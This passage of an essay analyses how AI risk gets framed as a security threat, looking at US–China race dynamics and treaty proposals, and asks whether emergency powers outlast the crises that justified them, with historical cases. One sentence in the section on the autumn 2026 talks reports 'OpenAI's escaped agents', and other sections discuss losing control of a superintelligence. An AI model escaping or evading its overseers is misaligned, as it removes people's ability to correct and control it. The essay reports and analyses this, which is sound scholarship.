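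Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do too little to reduce the danger. His abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, explains such failures by rivalry among the great powers. No world body can speak and act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the strongest states agree. Three conditions influence these states: the stability of the distribution of power, the power and interests of the domestic groups that press security claims on the state, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions lead governments to fear "the Other" more than the danger they share.

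His cases also include at least partial successes, such as the response to the ozone hole. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals while aiming thousands of nuclear warheads at each other, so rivalry alone can't explain why other attempts failed. The size of the sacrifice must matter too. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals, and generals didn't think giving them up would put their countries at a military disadvantage.

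Other scholars look for causes of failure that would remain even if the great powers got along. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded. They connect the failures to ideas about time, because a warning of extinction requires people to think of humanity's time as finite. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, thinks nuclear powers are unwilling to disarm partly because the routines of deterrence give them a stable sense of identity. With so few cases, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

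### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution. An American committee, guided largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, then proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous atomic plants. This would make cheating easier to detect, because any national uranium mine would be illegal and inspectors would not have to work out whether it was for bombs or for power stations.

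President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. On June 14 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His speech was a securitizing move on behalf of humanity that proposed a designed endgame, a world monopoly over the dangerous technology.

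The two sides could not agree on who should give up what first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and forgo building a bomb of its own. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before settling the details of control. On July 1 the US Navy tested an atomic bomb on a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

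Historians disagree about whether any version of the plan could have worked. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies had already obtained details of the American design. The case is therefore good evidence that talk of human survival can fail to restrain rivals, but much weaker evidence that such talk makes rivalry worse, because the arms race had started without it.

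In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that states now behave as if nuclear deterrence will succeed forever, because it has not failed so far. If a dangerous arrangement becomes normal once it is in place, planners have a reason to seek an agreement on AI early.

### Existential security and its critics

Sears did not conclude from this history that people should stop calling such dangers matters of security. In an earlier article, *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a new framework for security policy that would protect humankind from threats of human origin that could cause at least the collapse of civilization, and at worst extinction. He thought that treating these as national security questions could make them worse, since the usual tools of national security are military force and the balance of power. A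 government that set out to protect humanity would look for mutual restraint.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcome Sears's attempt to be explicit about what security means, but doubt that humanity can simply replace the state in the theory. Olaf Corry also distinguished threats from risks in climate politics.

Critics of the phrase "threat to humanity" first ask who gets to speak for humanity. Governments and empires have often treated some people as less than fully human, and have used violence in humanity's name. Describing humanity as a single endangered species also hides that some people create far more of the danger than others, and that some are far more exposed to it.

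Sears also gave risks the role that security theory had reserved for threats. But risks may be distant and uncertain, and there is always another one. If governments may take exceptional measures against anything that might one day lead to catastrophe, they will always have a reason to do so. Hobson and Corry see Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance as the most dramatic sign so far of where this could lead.

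Their last objection is about who would do the protecting. Modern security practices developed with the national security state of the 1940s and still involve secrecy, exceptional measures and thinking in terms of "us and them". Hobson and Corry fear that applying these practices on a planetary scale would empower "a global security elite" that works through existing international hierarchies and presents its own interests as those of humanity. They do not discuss the halt treaty that Scher and colleagues later drafted, but their worry applies to it. The two governments on its first Executive Council would make rules for eight billion people, most of them citizens of neither country.

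These objections show how an appeal to humanity could go wrong, but not that it would be worse than an appeal to national security, which is what Sears compared it with. Under national security, the same two governments would still be the most powerful actors and would have less reason to consider anyone else. Hobson and Corry themselves describe the question as open. A treaty's drafters could meet part of their criticism by giving other states a vote, but each additional vote would make quick decisions harder.

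### How American and Chinese officials talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both stories in American writing about AI. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific groups, and two news organizations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They used text-analysis software to label passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary", "regulation" and "militarization". The first codes came from the theory, and they added others after an initial reading. They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

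Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found two patterns in the government texts. In the threat pattern, writers name an adversary, stress urgency and call for exceptional or military responses. In the risk pattern, they describe diffuse future harms and propose monitoring and regulation. The contrast is clearest between the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Militarization made up 10.67 per cent of codings in the commission's report and 1.60 per cent in the order, while regulation made up 3.34 and 20.32 per cent respectively. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times.

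Most of the scientific and technical texts presented humanity as the thing to protect, but they called for different kinds of response. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, warned of catastrophe and recommended research and international governance, which fits the risk pattern. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement compared AI with nuclear war, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as a threat text. They group Aschenbrenner's essay with national security texts because it presents China as the danger and the "free world" as the thing to protect.

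The study shows that both vocabularies exist, but not how common they are. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells selected 25 texts for their relevance to security and risk, so the counts do not describe American debate as a whole. The two documents also differ in date, purpose and the president at the time, and any of these could account for the gap. For example, a commission on national security was likely to write about the military whatever its view of AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that threat language was more common under Trump than under Biden, but call their evidence inconclusive. They also did not measure the effects of any text. Trump revoked the executive order, their main example of calm risk management, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

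Jinghan Zeng's 2021 article *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* argues that China's central government has also used security language about AI, mainly to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public behind its plans for the technology. Old anxieties about falling behind foreign powers and the Communist Party's concern for its own survival made this language persuasive. Zeng also thought the strategy could backfire, because a more inward-looking and nationalistic approach would hinder China's AI ambitions.

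That is different from a race to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is running one. They think the story of a race comes largely from the United States, where technology companies do much of the lobbying. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly finds that big AI companies adopted the language of national security when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Such language presents a choice between reasonable policies as a question of national survival, which makes regulation hard to defend. This is the domestic influence that Sears described, and the securitizing actors include companies that profit from fast development. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep acting as though it already is.

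### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to a single project, in which the United States would race to build superintelligence before China. They accept the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument. One is that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

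A Chinese government that shared these beliefs would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or a limited conventional strike. China might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep the project secret, although the size of the data centres would make that very hard. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

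Winning the race would also be dangerous. A decisive advantage is possible only if AI improves extremely fast near the end, which is when people would be most likely to lose control of it. If they kept control, the few officials or executives in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Advocates of an American project usually want it to protect democracy, but it would have to be fast and secret, so voters would have little chance to influence it. Critics of the urgency argument will find this the most useful part of the paper, because the concentration of power follows from the planners' own premises.

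Katzke and Futerman think states deciding whether to race for advanced AI face something closer to a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Many people assume instead that states must race, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

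Suppose a government believes that its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is greater than one in nine. With these payoffs, even inspections that are far from perfect could give each side enough confidence to hold back.

The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a government would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a high number, since he believes a country with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to work on safety. We can use the game to clarify this disagreement, but not to determine how good or bad winning would be.

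Another of their examples shows how fear of a rival can outweigh fear of extinction. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they will build the superintelligence. This is the logic that Sears described, and leaders could follow it even if they fully accepted a warning that AI threatens humanity.

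Katzke and Futerman use their argument to support a treaty, not to oppose central plans in general. They expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They also doubt that a treaty would need the air strikes on rogue data centres that Yudkowsky has called for, because the fear of provoking a war might be enough. But satellite images cannot show whether the computers inside a building are training a forbidden system or a commercial one. Rendall and colleagues also warn that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

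In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would rely on fear more directly. Under their plan, the great powers would threaten to sabotage each other's most destabilizing AI projects. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht points out that this plan works by making AI a matter of national security, which invites the threats of sabotage.

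### Critch on pivotal acts

Urgency can also produce rivalry between research groups. Around 2022, some people who worried about AI, especially in MIRI's circle, discussed a plan called a "pivotal act", in which a single team, rather than a state or coalition of states, would use a powerful AI to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. A standard example was destroying the world's advanced computer chips.

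Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected in a 2022 post titled *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He was concerned mainly with what would happen while a team was planning the act. The team's leaders, he argued, would have to recruit people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would notice and become less willing to cooperate. Distrust would also spread inside the team, as newcomers with different opinions came to be seen as possible traitors. If the team eventually got a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could stop them or defend themselves.

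Critch accepted that someone might need to stop dangerous AI projects by force, but denied that this gave a private AI developer the right to do it. He preferred that developers show governments and other legitimate institutions the danger and persuade them to act. His argument is a prediction based on how organizations behave, and no case has tested it. Yudkowsky answered the general point later that year in a long essay on why he expected AI to kill everyone. He argued that if a careful group built a safe but limited AI and did nothing decisive with it, a less careful group would soon build a deadly one.

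Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to stop the development of advanced AI through a treaty, which answers much of Critch's objection, though it still partly applies to countries outside the treaty. A government that expects foreign powers to bomb its data centres has the same reasons to work secretly and hastily as a company that expects a rival to sabotage its computers.

### When national measures protect everyone

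The history of biological weapons suggests that rivalry and safety are sometimes compatible. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The United States had nuclear weapons and little need for biological ones, and good reason not to show poorer countries how to make a cheap substitute. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite this as a case where states first acted for their own security and only later negotiated a treaty.

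They see similar possibilities in AI. A government that fears a biological attack on its own people might make developers limit what their models can do in biology, or require closer checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would also make foreigners safer. If the United States makes its companies protect their models from Chinese spies, it also makes theft harder for terrorists. A government can do these things without waiting for the rest of the world to agree. In their view, who or what a government says is threatened matters less than how it describes the danger and what it then does.

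The Soviet Union, however, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest programme of such weapons in history. The treaty had no inspection system, so the Soviet government could violate it while remaining a party. American restraint may still have reduced the total danger, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells believe, but the Soviet Union did not reciprocate.

Nixon also gave up something his country hardly needed. Screening DNA orders would be a similarly small sacrifice, since neither Washington nor Beijing gains much power by letting strangers buy dangerous sequences. Limits on the most capable AI systems are closer to the atomic case, because each government would be giving up what it most fears the other will have.

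### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss these dangers while continuing to compete. After a September summit, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*.

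Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contained that promise. The promise would extend a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

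None of these reported commitments would oblige either country to slow down or admit an inspector. Trump has meanwhile proclaimed, in a statement Rendall and colleagues quote, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Sears's theory would predict this combination of general agreement about humanity and continued competition over anything that affects national power. Katzke and Futerman could reply that resolving a trust dilemma has to start somewhere, and that an incident channel lets each side learn how the other behaves at little risk to itself. Planners can add that the talks followed a summer of alarming news about OpenAI's escaped agents. The timing fits their view that fear makes governments cooperate, but doesn't prove it.

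On November 30 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin improving itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI.

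Burnham's warning has the form of a securitizing move, including a point of no return, but he proposes ordinary regulation. This is close to what Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend, and it answers some of Hobson and Corry's fears because nobody would gain the power to bomb a data centre. The proposal is also modest, since nothing in its four headings would stop a government from signing the compact and continuing to race. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September. If the negotiations drag on, his appeal to all of humanity will have delayed domestic legislation.

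## Do emergency powers outlast the emergencies that justified them?

Wæver expected leaders who gain special powers to be slow to give them up. The economic historian Robert Higgs made a similar but testable claim in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American government grew mainly in bursts, during wars and depressions. After each crisis it gave up most of its new powers but not all of them, so it stayed larger than it would have been if its earlier growth had simply continued. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

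Higgs gave several reasons why emergency powers outlast emergencies. Agencies set up in a crisis look for new work when it ends, businesses that profit from these agencies lobby to keep them, and voters get used to things they would once have refused. Laws also remain in force. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with Germany and its allies. President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in peacetime, in March 1933, to close every bank in the country, and Congress approved this three days later.

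Higgs did not think that every crisis has this effect. The depression of the 1890s was among the worst in American history but added little to the government's powers. Higgs argued that this was because President Grover Cleveland and most other leaders of the time still believed intervention was none of the government's business.

### Germany under Article 48

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take "necessary measures", with the army's help if needed, when public order was seriously endangered. He could suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and the privacy of the home. The Reichstag, the German parliament, could cancel any measure, but it never passed the law meant to settle the details.

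Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article well over a hundred times, at first mainly against uprisings and later to deal with the hyperinflation of 1923. By the mid-1920s order had returned, and the article was rarely used.

Rule by emergency decree returned to Germany in July 1930, when the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree. The Reichstag cancelled the decree, so Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and reissued the decree. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. No government could then find a stable majority, and in 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws while Hindenburg issued some sixty emergency decrees. The day after the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties "until further notice". It stayed in force until the Allies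 defeated Germany twelve years later.

Ebert and Hindenburg both used Article 48, but only Ebert's emergencies ended. Under Ebert, parliament could form a majority and take its powers back. After 1930 the parties could not agree on how to govern or how to stop the president from governing without them. Article 48 let Hindenburg's advisers rule without parliament for nearly three years and gave Hitler a legal way to begin his dictatorship, though it did not cause the Depression or win votes for the Nazis.

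### India, 1975–1977

Article 352 of India's constitution allowed the president, on the government's advice, to proclaim an emergency if war or "internal disturbance" threatened the country's security. On June 12, 1975, a court found that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken election law and annulled her election to parliament. Her opponents called for mass protests. Late on June 25, she had the president proclaim an emergency on grounds of internal disturbance. India was already under an emergency proclaimed for its 1971 war with Pakistan. That war lasted thirteen days, but the government had never lifted the emergency.

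Indira Gandhi's government detained more than 100,000 people without trial, censored newspapers and postponed elections. It also ran a campaign that sterilized millions, many of them under pressure. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled four to one that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment in court, even if it was unlawful.

The emergency lasted 21 months. In January 1977 Gandhi unexpectedly called an election, for reasons that historians still dispute, and lost in March. Her government withdrew the emergency before leaving office. The next government amended the constitution so that only war, external aggression or armed rebellion could justify a national emergency. The amendment also prevented any emergency from suspending the right to go to court over life and personal liberty.

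No Indian government has proclaimed a national emergency since, and the government's powers ended up narrower than before the crisis, which makes India the clearest case against the ratchet effect. But some of those powers later grew again. Gandhi returned to office in 1980 and brought back detention without trial in a new law that year. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Narendra Modi's government has also used formal emergency powers against opposition-governed states, and has ruled widely by executive decree without declaring a national emergency.

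### The United States since 1976

A Senate committee found in 1973 that the United States had been in a state of emergency for forty years. Four declarations were still in force, the oldest issued by Roosevelt during the banking crisis. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that rested on old declarations and set rules for new ones. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that a president must announce an emergency publicly, that it lapses after a year unless renewed, and that Congress can vote to end it. The act does not list the president's emergency powers, which come from many other laws.

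The yearly expiry has not had its intended effect, because a president can renew an emergency by publishing a short notice. Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979, after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency was still in force in June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Presidents had renewed at least 44 of the emergencies on that list within the previous year, and The Preamble puts the total in force at 48. Trump declared another in August, over the security of the electricity grid (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Two weeks later he renewed, for the 25th year in a row, the emergency that George W. Bush declared after the September 11 attacks (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). In his 2024 notice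 for the same emergency, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, Joe Biden gave the reason that "the terrorist threat continues".

These totals overstate the problem. Most of the emergencies support economic sanctions on foreigners, and many others have ended. Presidents declared 28 emergencies from 1979 through 1999, and only six of those were still being renewed in the past year. George H. W. Bush, for example, ended the South Africa emergency in 1991 as that country dismantled apartheid.

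Some surviving emergencies, however, have grown well beyond their first purpose. One declared in 1995 began with a ban on developing Iran's oil, and presidents have expanded it six times since, most recently in February 2026. New declarations have also become more frequent. A *New York Times* analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review found that presidents declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025. By the Brennan Center's list, Trump declared nine in about the first seven months of his second term, including one over the trade deficit that he used to impose tariffs on most of the world.

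Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers. A 1983 Supreme Court decision invalidated that procedure, so Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 it voted twice to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Biden ended that emergency on his first day in office, and Trump restored it the day he returned. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, three years after it began, with a resolution that Biden signed.

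### France, 2015–2017

France passed its emergency law in 1955, during the war in Algeria. The government can declare a state of emergency for twelve days, and parliament has to approve any extension. President François Hollande declared one on the night of November 13, 2015, when terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. Parliament extended it six times, partly because further attacks followed, including one in Nice that killed 86.

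Police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's warrant, and the interior minister put more than 400 people under house arrest. Some of the first people confined were climate activists who the government thought might disrupt the UN climate conference in Paris. They had no connection with terrorism, but the law allowed the minister to confine anyone whose behaviour seemed to threaten public order.

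France's state of emergency ended on November 1, 2017. Two days earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had signed a law that made milder versions of its main powers part of ordinary law. The interior minister could still confine a suspect to one town, and local officials could still close a mosque, but only to prevent terrorism. Searches of homes now needed a judge's approval. Parliament had set these provisions to expire at the end of 2020, but extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021.

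France now gives the authorities powers that it had never before allowed in peacetime without an emergency. Macron's defenders could fairly say that these powers are narrower than the emergency ones and under closer control by the courts. But anyone who counts only declared emergencies would miss the change and record France as a case in which the emergency ended on time.

### The bomb after Germany

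Advocates of a single project to build advanced AI often take the Manhattan Project as their model. The physicists who first urged the American government to study an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German programme had barely advanced beyond the laboratory. The American project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak, continued at full speed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test.

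Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project when he learned there was no German bomb. In a 1985 essay, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat left on Christmas Eve that year, after security officers had accused him of spying and he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. As far as anyone knows, he was the only scientist who quit on moral grounds. He thought most of the others stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

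The emergency had not ended, since the war with Japan continued until August 1945. Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed in September 1944, before anyone had seen the Strasbourg papers, that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". The project's leaders thus adopted a new reason for it while the old one was fading, and after the war they found another in the Soviet Union. Congress moved the work from the army to a civilian commission in 1947, but production continued.

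A technology project is harder to undo than a power of arrest. India's government could release its prisoners, but no government could erase physicists' knowledge of how to build a bomb. Superintelligence might be similarly hard to undo, because a state that built it in an emergency would still have it afterward.

### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) judged 115 of the 853 declarations of emergency they collected to be unlawful, or fewer than one in seven. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate their constitutions. Violations were also more common where the constitution required a second chamber of parliament to approve the emergency, perhaps because some governments ignore a requirement they do not expect to meet.

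The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was stronger. One possible reason is that a government acting in a hurry is more likely to break a rule when there are more of them. But a government can keep emergency powers too long without breaking the law. The American emergency over Iran is lawful and has lasted for more than 46 years.

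Other work by Bjørnskov and Voigt comes closer to showing a ratchet. They find that countries that put emergency provisions into their constitutions are very unlikely ever to remove them. The option of emergency rule therefore persists, though a government may leave it unused for decades.

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, who studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They combined records of declared emergencies with thousands of experts' ratings of each country's democracy, and adjusted for factors such as economic development and inequality. In the first version of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), they concluded that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. In the second, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the figure rose to 75 per cent. These are relative increases. If a democracy normally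 had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in a given year, its chance during an emergency would be 3.2 or 3.5 per cent. Most democracies that declare an emergency therefore do not decline.

In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney report that 86 per cent of the declines in democracy that coincided with a state of emergency ended in its collapse. Their main example is Turkey, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups.

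But Erdoğan's government had been putting pressure on judges and journalists for years before the coup attempt. A state of emergency can speed up a democratic decline already under way, or a ruler who wants more power can declare an emergency as the next step toward getting it. A severe crisis can also cause both the emergency and the decline. Adjusting for wealth and inequality does not distinguish between these possibilities, since neither measures a leader's intentions. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this ambiguity in their first abstract, where they compared an emergency to a fever, a symptom of illness that may also make the patient worse.

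Comparing emergencies with different triggers can help show whether emergency powers themselves harm democracy. Leaders cannot arrange natural disasters, so if the powers themselves are harmful, democracy should also decline after emergencies declared over such disasters. In *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024) examined 170 countries from 1960 to 2019, comparing each country with its own average and removing worldwide trends. Emergencies declared over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with a decline in democracy. Emergencies over terrorism had no detectable effect, and emergencies over natural disasters were associated with an improvement.

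The improvement of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 is suspiciously large, given that a disaster by itself was associated with a gain of only about 0.01. Emergencies after floods and earthquakes are also probably shorter and more local than those after a coup, so the comparison does not hold the powers themselves constant. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any declaration of emergency harms democracy. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz likewise finds decline after man-made emergencies but not after natural disasters.

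*Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience* (Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider, 2024) is more pessimistic. It counted floods, storms, droughts, wildfires and landslides in 97 democracies over three-year periods. A one-standard-deviation rise in that count made democratic backsliding almost 1.5 times more likely, partly because governments responded to protests with prolonged emergencies and repression. The two findings are compatible because Rydén and colleagues looked for changes in the year of a disaster, in countries of every type, while Beacham and colleagues studied the effect of repeated disasters on democracies. A single flood may bring people together, but a government that has failed to cope with several has more to fear from its critics.

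The emergency powers available to leaders may also influence how they act. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, find that where the rules make it easy to declare an emergency, governments do so more often over natural disasters but not over political turmoil. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, which covers democracies since 1816, finds that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to foment international conflict. To avoid confusing cause and effect, it uses differences in how detailed constitutions are. This approach works only if that detail affects the strength of emergency powers but has no other connection with war, which is open to doubt because countries with long, detailed constitutions differ from others in many ways.

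*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago's law review, suggests that after terrorist attacks, democracy is more likely to suffer from the buildup of state security agencies and from bitter politics than from formal emergency powers. That would fit France, where the lasting change came in an ordinary law.

These studies give good reason to worry about emergencies that leaders declare against human opponents, but little reason to think that emergency powers by themselves ruin healthy democracies. This is only partly reassuring for a legislature deciding whether to grant such powers, because it cannot always tell in advance which leaders will abuse them, and later leaders may inherit them.

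### Posner and Vermeule's defence of the executive

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the ratchet as a general rule. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they treat security and liberty as goods that governments have to trade against each other. They expect a government that works reasonably well to give up some liberty for security when a threat grows and to restore it when the threat recedes. They argue that the executive is best placed to judge the balance in a crisis because it has the most information, can act fast and can keep secrets, so judges and legislators should mostly defer to it until the danger has passed.

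They are comparing presidents with judges, not claiming that presidents judge wisely or always act in good faith. A court can also be wrong to block a security measure, and people may die as a result. Judges know less about the threat than the officials they overrule, and their position does not make them immune to panic or prejudice.

Posner and Vermeule dispute the ratchet, asking why a government that could change its policy in one direction could not change it back. They find most answers vague. They also point to American history. If each crisis had permanently reduced liberty, Americans should have very little of it by now. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during the Civil War, and it returned afterwards. The government prosecuted critics of the First World War, yet over the following decades the courts gave free speech more protection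 than it had ever had. During the Second World War the government interned Americans of Japanese descent, and it later apologized and paid compensation.

Posner and Vermeule also argue that a power which remains after a crisis is not necessarily a mistake, because people may have learned from the crisis that the danger was always greater than they thought. Airport screening outlasted the hijackings that led to it, and few passengers would want to abolish it. In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Vermeule argue that Americans worry too much about dictatorship, because elections and public opinion restrain a modern president more than legal limits do.

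Much of this is compatible with Higgs, who expected the government to give up most of its crisis powers. He also wrote mostly about taxes, agencies and economic controls, while Posner and Vermeule write mostly about civil liberties. Free speech can recover after a war even if the wartime tax system remains. American liberty has also grown since 1918 for other reasons, including the civil rights movement, and that growth may have hidden any lasting losses from the wars.

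The National Emergencies Act supplies the kind of mechanism that Posner and Vermeule ask for. A president can continue an emergency with a signature, but opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to end it against his will. So an emergency can survive even when most of Congress opposes it, as Trump's did in 2019. Posner and Vermeule could answer that this mechanism explains very few of the emergencies on the list. Majorities in Congress have usually supported sanctions on Iran and would probably have voted to continue them, and a power that lasts because elected politicians want it is not evidence of a ratchet.

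### Covid-19 and the cost of waiting

Before the pandemic, the history of American states seemed to support Higgs. The R Street Institute's *Checks Balances and Emergencies* (2021) describes how governments gained more and more power over individual rights as they dealt with fires, riots, wars and terrorism. Schwab, in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, agrees that these powers grew but considers the growth sensible. The first American states gave their governors very little authority because colonists had suffered under royal governors, and legislatures then deliberately expanded that authority over two centuries.

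In 2020 all fifty governors used their emergency powers, often in new ways, and many legislatures took some of those powers back. By Schwab's count, sixteen states with about 43 per cent of the American population have shifted emergency power from governors to legislatures. Fifteen changed their laws or constitutions, and in Michigan a court made the shift at the legislature's request. In some states an emergency now ends after as little as ten days unless the legislature extends it. Other changes forbid governors to close businesses or restrict religious services. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed such limits, so the legislature put them to the voters, who approved them as constitutional amendments in May 2021.

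Schwab calls all this a "shortsighted and constitutionally suspect overcorrection". Kentucky's governor, for instance, has thirty days to deal with the aftermath of a tornado before a part-time legislature must return to approve more time. If it does not, federal aid may stall too. Schwab was formerly Pennsylvania's general counsel, the governor's chief lawyer, so he was on the side that lost. He leaves to future research the question of whether the new limits have made any state's response slower or less effective. But his worry is reasonable, because a government that uses its powers too freely in one crisis may lack them in the next.

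Delay can be deadly. Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated in May 2020 that if Americans had begun distancing one week earlier, about 36,000 fewer would have died by May 3, a reduction of more than half. Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in November 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Both figures come from models, which assume that people would have obeyed the rules equally well when fewer of them were ill. But infections were doubling every few days, so delay was deadly even if the exact figures are wrong.

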